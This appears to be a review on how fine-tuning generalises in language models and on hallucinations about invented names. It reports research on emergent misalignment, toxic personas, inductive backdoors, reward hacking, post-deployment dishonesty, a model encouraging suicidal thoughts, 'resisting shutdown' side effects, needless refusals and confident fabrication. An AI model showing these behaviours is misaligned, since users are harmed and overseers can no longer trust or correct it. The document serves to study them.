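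If the model learned faster because it had identified itself as Axolotl, it should give that name when asked who it is. From the third round on, it named Axolotl more often than either of the other two chatbots. But the rate declined after the second round, apart from one spike, and by the sixth it was below its starting point, while the behaviour kept its lead. The model may have forgotten the name as training continued. The descriptions had also made the model's replies shorter, which could have helped it learn regardless of whether it identified as Axolotl. Comparing it with a version trained on descriptions of other chatbots, but not Axolotl, would help rule this out.

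Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model may first infer a description ("answers in German") and then look up the name for it. Alternatively, training may have given the name and the description such similar vectors that German text activates both. Only a model using the first mechanism should be able to answer further questions, such as whether it is named after an amphibian.

### Answering as if in the 19th century

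The training text in these experiments described how Axolotl behaves, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that no example describes or demonstrates. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 2025).

The data support one kind of inference much better than the other. The distances make it nearly certain that City 50337 is Paris. Old bird names are evidence of when a text was written, but not of the year when a user asks a question, so they don't support an answer of "1850".

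The effect isn't limited to datasets about birds. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of small fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour outside their own subject. One of the eight behaviours they studied was answering as if in the 19th century. They selected the datasets by their effect on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. Of the datasets selected for the 19th-century behaviour, 85% increased it in all five models.

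However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same dataset again. Betley and colleagues had also seen this instability. A single training run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has a particular side effect, or that it has none.

Narrow training can make a model behave harmfully across many subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case, the training examples were code with security holes. Harmless-looking data can also produce harmful personas. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced this effect on Qwen3-14B.

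### The broadest pattern that fits

A model trained on old bird names can change its answers on other subjects too. One explanation is that it adopts the broadest hypothesis that fits the data. Both "this speaker lives in the 19th century" and "this speaker uses old names, but only for birds" would account for the names, but the second adds a restriction that nothing in the data supports.

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. If $D$ is the training data, $B$ the broad hypothesis and $N$ the narrow one, then

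$$\frac{p(B \mid D)}{p(N \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid B)}{p(D \mid N)} \cdot \frac{p(B)}{p(N)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the old names about equally well, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1. The second fraction therefore determines which hypothesis is more probable, and it depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. Ordinary training text includes work by many 19th-century authors, but by few modern authors who use old names only for birds. Suppose this makes the broad hypothesis 20 times as probable as the narrow one. Adding more bird names to the fine-tuning data won't change that ratio.

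Training examples on other subjects can make the narrow hypothesis more probable than the broad one. If the broad hypothesis starts out 20 times as probable, and a modern answer about trains has a probability of 0.9 under the narrow hypothesis and 0.1 under the broad one, each such answer divides that ratio by 9. Two answers reduce it to about 0.25, making the narrow hypothesis about four times as probable as the broad one. Training adjusts weights rather than comparing a list of hypotheses, so this calculation describes only the expected result. By this calculation, a little data on other subjects should undo much of the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data reversed emergent misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to the misbehaviour.

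### The assistant as a term to fill in

Marks, Lindsey and Olah applied this reasoning to a chatbot's character in their persona selection model, which Anthropic published in February 2026. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises it, a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, because knowing who is speaking helps it predict the next word. Later training turns it into a chatbot by making it mostly play one character, the helpful assistant, without removing the others.

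On this view, the model has to fill in the properties of the term "the assistant", much as it does with "wug". Developers state some of these properties and demonstrate others, and the model infers the rest from the kind of speaker who would have written the examples. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that no developer chose.

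*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters to test how far the models would go to infer an AI assistant's traits. Such stories contain no direct evidence about an AI assistant, but the characters' traits could still transfer to it. According to the paper's title, assistants absorb traits from the characters they resemble.

A trait learned in one subject can appear in others. When *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers by a particular character, the character's traits appeared in the models' answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confident fabrication appeared much more strongly than malice.

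*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern in model activations that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. This is better evidence that the pattern affects behaviour than a correlation would be, but it doesn't show that every case of broad generalisation works through a persona.

### Spread by resemblance

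A rival account explains the misbehaviour without a change of character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that it spreads to questions that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour would. Before a model's harmful fine-tuning, they averaged its activations over the training prompts and measured how far the activation for each test question was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the questions that had been closer. Over 12 settings, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

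This is the same dispute as the one about penguins and bats, with a persona in place of the category. The correlation shows that resemblance to the training data affects how strongly the new behaviour appears, but a persona could produce the same pattern if prompts similar to that data evoked it more easily. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need questions that are unlike the training data but that the supposed persona would clearly answer differently.

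Some apparent cases may not be broad generalisation. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B seemed to become misaligned after fine-tuning on several ordinary, harmless datasets. Reading the answers showed that the usual scoring method had counted several types of response that don't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. The post still describes the effect as real, but smaller than the scores implied.

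A model can also learn to associate a behaviour with a superficial feature of the prompt, such as its format or phrasing. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched released models for behaviours that appear in the wrong context. On the prompts their automated search found for needless refusals, GPT-5.1 refused 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 1% of the time. The search looked for prompts that cause trouble, so the rates in ordinary use must be much lower. These failures suggest that a model may learn to link a cue to a response without inferring anything about who is speaking.

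### Which other traits change

If the persona explanation were complete, teaching a model a trait should have similar side effects regardless of the teaching method, because the same character would fit in each case. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 traits and three models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They induced each trait by several methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that express the trait, and fine-tuning on 50 examples. They then measured how all the other traits changed.

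The side effects of fine-tuning a model on a trait correlated at 0.71 with those of fine-tuning other models on the same trait, but only at 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. The researchers ran each combination once, so random variation will have lowered both figures. It can't easily explain the gap, since it also affected the comparison across models. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the result challenges the strong form of the persona selection model.

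Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, and more punitive, by 0.62. The first effect would surprise a developer, because research on human personality predicts that cooperative people would be less willing to help with something harmful. Over all the trait pairs, predictions based on human psychology correlated with the real changes at 0.32, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well. Instructing the model to show the trait, an inexpensive test that requires no training, worked better than either. Its side effects correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.58.

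### Limiting the spread

Predicting how far a known trait will spread to new subjects appears to be easier than predicting which other traits will change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user in one subject, then tested them in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another subject, the two follow a line:

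$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all the models well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers left a model out of the fit, the line predicted that model less accurately, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery.

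Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, reduced unsafe advice in new subjects mainly by making the model learn less in the original one, so they mostly moved it along the same line. Training only three layers near the model's output lowered the line's slope. For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were.

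If $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases and 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, the formula predicts unsafe advice in 55% of the do-it-yourself answers with the steeper slope and 45% with the shallower one. The choice of layers made little difference to flattery, which was about as common in the new subjects as in the one the models had trained on.

A behaviour also spreads more widely when a model learns it in a role close to the ordinary assistant. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models while a prompt assigned them a role, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". One of the trained behaviours, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), stayed partly confined to the role in which the model had learned it. The researchers then repeated the training after first teaching the model to respond in that role as it would by default. The measure of confinement fell from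 18.5 points to −0.1 for the mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for the competitor.

Inoculation prompting uses this dependence on context. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the examples are no longer evidence of a bad character. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token for this purpose, putting it in prompts as a label for the assistant's environment. The model should then misbehave only when the token is present.

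It only partly did so. With an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment score on questions outside the training subject was 0.17. The score rose to 0.37 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, 0.33 for a simulation and 0.27 for a sandbox. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought the behaviour back. The model had associated the misbehaviour with the token and with related English words, but largely ignored whether the prompt said the condition applied.

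A model's character can also change within a conversation, without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role. Llama 3.3 70B moved away from that role while talking with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a set range along that direction reduced the problem.

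### What reviewers of the data can miss

An inference like the one from bird names is unsafe because nobody stated it and because it changes the model's behaviour on subjects that are not in the training data. A developer who checks every name will find that each one really was used for a bird. The pattern exists only in the examples taken together, and the change in behaviour appears only when someone asks the trained model about something other than birds.

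Ye and colleagues measured how well experts can predict such changes. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each received datasets of about 150 questions and answers and chose which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce in a model. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. Training on one dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress led a model to respond to criticism with repeated apologies.

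In 63% of cases, the experts named a behaviour that the dataset produced. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of them produced. When only the behaviour that a dataset had been selected for counted as correct, the experts scored 21% and the model 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%. Automated screening may therefore catch some of what people miss.

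The experts knew that each dataset had a side effect and had only eight to choose from. A developer has no such list and can't test a trained model for every possible change. Later sections cover how to search without a list by asking the model what it has learned or by reading its activations. Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. A business-skills dataset that Anthropic had used to train it turned out to increase its dishonesty after deployment, and the company used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

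## Terms that refer to nothing

When a model identifies City 50337 as Paris, thousands of training examples support the answer. Models can also describe things they have no evidence about. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting. The model didn't recognise the name, but it continued with "Pickleball". Text that begins this way nearly always names a sport next, so a model trained to continue text will name one too.

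A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to give information about a term, for example by saying that it is unknown. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Developers have to train models to abstain because predicting text mostly rewards plausible guesses.

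Abstaining is harder when a question presupposes that something exists. A model can answer "Does entermolecule chemistry exist?" with "no". But "Where was entermolecule chemistry discovered?" presupposes that someone discovered it, and the model accepts that assumption if it names any place. To answer truthfully, it has to reject the question. It has probably seen few examples of this, since people who ask where something was discovered are usually asking about something real.

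### Building names for things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how often models abstain when asked about 62,411 invented names. Some are terms from medicine, science and law, and the others are entities, meaning particular events, places or creative works. "Entermolecule chemistry" is one of the terms, and a program built it as follows:

1. Take a real term, "nuclear chemistry".
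2. Split two other real words, "enteric" and "macromolecule", at familiar prefixes or suffixes and join the pieces to make "entermolecule".
3. Replace half of the words in the real term, which gives "entermolecule chemistry".
4. Search for the result in Dolma, a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discard it if it occurs even once.

The program also recombines whole words, as in "levamisole dermatitis". For entities, it joins a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". The paper's table lists 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities, which add up to the stated total. The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, probably by mistake.

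A phrase that doesn't occur in Dolma may still refer to something. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that Dolma may lack some real names and that it ends in 2023. A phrase can also make sense the first time anyone uses it. For example, a doctor could write "levamisole dermatitis" about a patient whose skin became inflamed in reaction to the drug levamisole, and colleagues would understand. The method works better for names like "Battle for Wagner", which refer to something only if the battle took place.

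### How often models answer anyway

The researchers tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the tested models, read each reply and decided whether it abstained. On a sample of 120 replies, its decisions matched those of four human annotators at least as well as the annotators matched one another. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that don't abstain. For replies $r_1, \dots, r_N$,

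$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \text{ does not abstain}]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows the rates for the six core models. Each of the 17 sources of names counts equally in these averages, although one medical source supplied almost half of the names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
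|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

All six models hallucinated more often when asked what a name means than when asked whether the thing exists. Gemma 3 raises the averages considerably, but without it the average for meaning (22.8%) would still be more than twice the average for existence (10.2%).

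Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to presupposition, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model may correctly deny that something exists when asked directly, then describe it when the question assumes that it does. Yet "When did it first emerge?" assumes existence just as much as "What does it mean?", and every model did better on the questions about dates. Llama even did better on dates than on existence.

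The parts of a term often suggest a meaning but rarely a date. The researchers similarly propose that a question about meaning permits a wider range of plausible answers. In a smaller set of 1,060 terms, models also did worse on questions about a term's uses, the origin of its name and its relation to other concepts than on questions about dates and places. Neither explanation fits Gemma 3 well, because it answered most questions about dates and places as if the thing existed.

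### Reasoning, size and specialised training

On the same 1,060 terms, the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, set to low effort, wrongly accepted a term as real only 4% of the time, but it hallucinated on 55% of the questions about meaning and 73% of those about places. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated on 67% and 59%, respectively. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. However, Gemma 3 12B, which they didn't class as a reasoning model, hallucinated even more, on 87% and 85%. They also didn't compare versions of the same model that differed only in reasoning training, so other differences between the models may explain the higher rates.

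It is unclear whether more reasoning helped GPT-OSS. At medium effort, its rate on questions about places fell from 73% to 44%, but the model often reached the length limit before answering, so the 44% covers only the 260 of 1,060 questions it finished. Depending on how it would have answered the other 800, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 86%.

Larger models weren't consistently better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate on questions about meaning fell from 22.8% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% with 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% with 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 26.4% with 8 billion to 50.9% with 70 billion. A larger model may be better at composing a plausible meaning from a term's parts, but the study didn't test this.

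In three comparisons, models with additional training in a field were not consistently better than general models at recognising when a term doesn't belong to that field. The medical model MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral, another medical model, hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for the general model it was based on. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated on 90% of questions about legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

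All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The most capable was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted only 3% of the terms as real but hallucinated on 35% of the questions about their meaning.

### The difference between a guess and a claim

Tests of word learning reward a model for working out what a new word means from its parts. In PhantomBench, the same inference can count as a hallucination. "Enteric" means "relating to the intestine", so a model might infer that entermolecule chemistry is about molecules in the intestine. It could express this in two ways:

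- "Entermolecule chemistry is the study of molecules in the intestine."
- "I don't know this term. 'Enter-' can refer to the intestine, so it could mean the chemistry of molecules found there."

The first reply is a claim, so it counts as a hallucination. The second counts as abstention because it is presented as a guess. It states that the term is unfamiliar, gives the evidence for the guess, and uses "could mean" instead of "is", so the user knows that the meaning may be wrong and can judge the evidence.

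The paper describes any information about a nonexistent concept as a hallucination by definition, but its scoring is more lenient. The instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash count a reply as a hallucination only if it treats the term as real "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". More detailed instructions, used for a later analysis, list a guess based on a term's parts as one of five kinds of abstention. The hallucination rate therefore depends on how a model presents its inferences. That suits a study of whether models mislead users, but a researcher who wants to know which properties a model attributes to a term would also have to record the guesses.

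The scoring also leaves some cases unclear. "This probably refers to molecules in the intestine" is less certain than the first reply above, but it doesn't reveal that the model has never seen the term, so a judge could reasonably classify it either way. Another of the five kinds of abstention is a reply that avoids the question but treats the term as real, such as a statement that it wasn't released on a particular date. That reply would leave a user believing that the thing exists.

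Even a reply that clearly abstains can contain other errors. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name. It added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found that 23 contained specific claims about related things. They checked those claims on the web and found false information in 11 of the 23.

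The right response also depends on what the user asks for. Making up details is harmless when the task is to write fiction, as with the yalubalu. But if a user asks what an invented word like "drobbler" means and the prompt doesn't define it, the model should reply that it doesn't know the word, and may then offer a guess.

### Declining to answer about real things

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common terms and entities, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained far more often on the invented names than on the common ones. But the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, also tended to abstain more on common names, so their low rates may come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

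The researchers then asked about rare names, those that occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Such names matter in practice because medicine and law have many of them, and models are more likely to make things up about subjects that seldom appear in their training data. But checking thousands of answers about obscure subjects is difficult. If models treat invented names much as they treat rare ones, researchers can ask about invented names instead and won't need to check the answers.

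To test this, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question, and two categories, terms and entities. The rates for invented names correlated more strongly with those for rare names (0.755) than with those for common names (0.322). One of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so the invented names were absent from its training text too.

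The result supports using invented names to estimate how readily a model answers questions about rare ones. It is weaker evidence of how often those answers are wrong, because rare names have real properties and the model's answers may be right. Much of the correlation could also come from differences between models. If one model abstains on 90% of both invented and rare names and another on 20% of both, the correlation will be high even if neither model is more likely to abstain on the rare names it has learned nothing about.

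### How a model recognises a name

A model that abstains on unfamiliar names has to distinguish them from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction in the activations of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

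They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. The patterns are called latents. For each latent, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. If $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ are these shares, the score of a latent that detects unknown names is

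$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. To find latents that work for any kind of name, the researchers took each latent's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and selected the latent with the highest minimum. The best latents were in the middle layers. The one for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

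This shows only that the latent accompanies unknown names. To find out whether it affects the model's answers, the researchers changed the activations directly. They added a multiple of the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

When they did this with the latent for unknown names, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. With the latent for known names, it declined slightly less often overall, and it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe.

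The researchers also altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in the direction of the latent for unknown names. The model then declined to answer far fewer questions, which is evidence that it normally uses this direction when it declines. They had found the latents in the version of the model that preceded chat training, so that training seems to have taught the model to use a distinction it already made.

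The latent works partly by interfering with the retrieval of facts. Some of the model's components, called attention heads, carry facts from the last token of a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads draw less on unknown names than on known ones. Strengthening the latent for unknown names made these heads draw less on known names too.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also about twice as long as the activation, which put the model in a state it probably never reaches with ordinary text. The researchers therefore compared the results with the effects of adding ten random latents at the same strength.

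In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of internal features, active by default in any chat, that lead the model to reply that it can't answer. When the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for known answers suppress this group, and the model answers. The researchers tested this by strengthening the known-answer features while the model processed the question about Michael Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the same features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

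Contrary to the researchers' expectations, strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they have identified only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known answers were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a second kind of latent that may help detect such errors. In the chat model Gemma 2B, it responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, and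 its activity just before an answer helps predict whether the answer will be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time.

These mechanisms separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Most of the unknown names in Ferrando and colleagues' data belong to real things listed in the database Wikidata. The model may therefore process the names of an obscure film and an invented film similarly, which fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat rare and invented names alike. The effect of "levamisole dermatitis" is less clear, because both words are familiar and only the combination is new. The words might activate the features for known answers, as Karpathy's name did, but neither study tested such technical terms.

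### Bixonimania

Some chatbots search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps these chatbots abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Searching can't help if someone has published false information about the name.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by the blue light of screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it in early 2024. In the preprints, they thanked a colleague aboard the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they stated that the entire paper was made up. The journal Nature reported on the experiment in April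 2026.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't name the disease. The news site Dagens reports that the same system called the disease real or fake depending on how the user phrased the question.

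The fake preprints also misled researchers. The medical journal Cureus retracted a paper that had cited one of them, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. OpenAI responded that its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones. Google replied that the answers came from older models and that its tools encourage users to check sensitive information with professionals.

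The chatbots relied on a false source here, which differs from describing something they had no information about. A model guessing from the word alone would probably have described a psychiatric condition, because the ending "-mania" normally indicates one, as in "kleptomania". The chatbots instead mentioned blue light and eyelids, which are details from the fake papers. Presupposition can't explain all the answers either, because some users had never mentioned bixonimania.

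Trusting a false source and inferring properties without any source are different failures that need different remedies. Training a model to decline questions about unfamiliar names won't help if fake papers have made the name familiar. The model has to judge whether the papers are credible, and the sentence disclosing that the paper was made up should have been enough reason to reject it. But better judgement of sources won't stop a model from describing entermolecule chemistry, because it has no sources on the subject to judge.

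To measure the two separately, researchers could invent two similar diseases and publish papers on only one. Descriptions of the unpublished disease would show how much models make up, and any additional tendency to describe the published one would come from the papers. Within a description, a prevalence figure that matches the papers was probably copied, while one that appears nowhere in them was made up. Bixonimania is no longer suitable for this test because it now has a Wikipedia page and the right answer is that it is a hoax.

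### Invented findings in patients' cases

False information can also come from the user. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and doctors checked them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples of these inventions, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

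The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always choose their most probable output made no significant difference, so the errors weren't mainly due to random variation.

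These models had no fake papers to rely on, but their prompt presented the test as real. A doctor who reports a patient's serum neurostatin level has presumably ordered the test, so a model can reasonably assume by default that the test exists. But it has no basis for explaining what a high level means. It could instead say that it doesn't know the test and then discuss the rest of the case.

The warning prompt might also make models doubt real but uncommon tests, just as the most cautious models in PhantomBench tended to abstain more on common names. Adding cases with such tests would show whether it does.

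A single rate also gives every hallucination the same weight, however harmful it is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They sorted the errors by severity as well as counting them, because a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol have different consequences for a clinician who relies on them.

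## Listing candidate properties and scoring each one

A hallucination rate measures how often a model goes wrong, but a developer who introduces a new term also needs to know which properties the model attributes to it. The most direct way to find out is to write down possible properties and ask about each one. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Fix the exact text that introduces the word, such as "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla."
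2. Collect candidate properties.
3. Label each one as entailed, default or unsupported by that text, before seeing any of the model's answers.
4. Ask the model about each property in several wordings, with "can't tell" as one of the allowed answers.
5. Report the share of properties that the model accepts, separately for each label.

A model should accept all the entailed properties, most of the defaults and none of the unsupported ones. Its overall acceptance rate would not show whether it does. If 60% of the candidates are entailed or default, a model that accepts exactly those has a rate of 60%, but so does a model that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time.

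### Candidates from people

Psychologists have collected lists of properties, called semantic feature norms, since the 1970s. They ask many people to write down properties of a familiar thing, then count how many people gave each one. If "wug" stands for a beaver, a researcher can start the audit with the properties people list for beavers.

The properties in the norms depend on how researchers collected them. *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* (Antal and de Almeida, 2026) reviews the main English collections. The widely used McRae norms had about 30 people per word and kept a property only if at least five of them gave it. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues) kept properties even if only two people gave them. Some studies made participants choose a verb from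 a list, which led to entries such as "does make choice" for a restaurant menu. In a study that used pictures, people who saw a full toy basket mostly described the toys. Antal and de Almeida used drawings of single objects and had 100 people give three properties for each, which produced 78,000 answers.

Researchers usually remove category statements such as "is an animal" because they don't count them as proper features. An audit needs them because they are often the only entailed properties on the list. The CSLB files keep them, with a tag.

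As with breathing in the data behind *COMPS*, a property that people don't list may still be true. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) turned the McRae counts into preferences between two opposite properties. If $n_A$ of the 30 people listed one property for a thing and $n_B$ listed its opposite, the preference for the first is

$$q = \frac{n_A + \epsilon}{n_A + n_B + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose eight people list "cool" for a cucumber and nobody lists "warm". The preference for "cool" is then 1, although 22 people mentioned neither. Most of the human scores were close to 0 or 1 for this reason, while the models' preferences, computed from the probabilities of sentences like "The cucumber is cool", were spread much more evenly. The counts therefore can't show how typical a property is. A researcher who wants to label defaults has to ask people about each property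 directly.

Asking directly also fills such gaps. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long neck. Most people list it for giraffes and swans, but when asked, they agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have one too.

The wording of this question affects the labels. Participants in the 2025 study were told to mark a property as true if it was sometimes true, such as "brown" for dogs. That is reasonable for a general collection, but a default has to be normally true, and many dogs aren't brown. People also disagree about the labels. At least five people judged each of 10,545 pairs of a thing and a property, and they were unanimous on only about 60%. An audit should record this disagreement or leave out the disputed properties, because a model can't be clearly wrong about a property that people dispute.

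### Candidates from models

A model can list properties much faster than a group of participants can. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had GPT-3 list properties for 1,854 kinds of objects. Before each question, the prompt showed three other objects with their properties from the McRae norms. Hansen and Hebart repeated this 30 times with different examples, then removed properties that rarely came up for an object.

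| Collection | Objects | Properties per object |
|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | 541 | 13.4 |
| CSLB norms | 638 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3, before removing rare properties | 1,854 | 102.1 |
| GPT-3, after removing rare properties | 1,854 | 67.4 |

Hansen and Hebart then used the overlap between two objects' lists to predict how similar people judge them to be. For the 317 objects in all three collections, the predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.62 for GPT-3, 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae. GPT-3's lists therefore predict similarity about as well as people's do. They could still contain false properties, because a few among 67 would hardly change the overlap between two lists. The researchers also point out that the three examples may have led GPT-3 to imitate the way people list properties, so its lists may leave out properties it could have produced.

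Norms and lists about beavers supply entailed and default properties, but few unsupported ones. A researcher can add unsupported ones by, for example, borrowing properties from gorillas or inventing a detail about where wugs live. The researcher can also ask the model to describe a wug, or to write a story about one, and split the text into separate claims. These claims can include additions that nobody would have thought to ask about, like the trip to Africa in GPT-3's sentence about the yalubalu.

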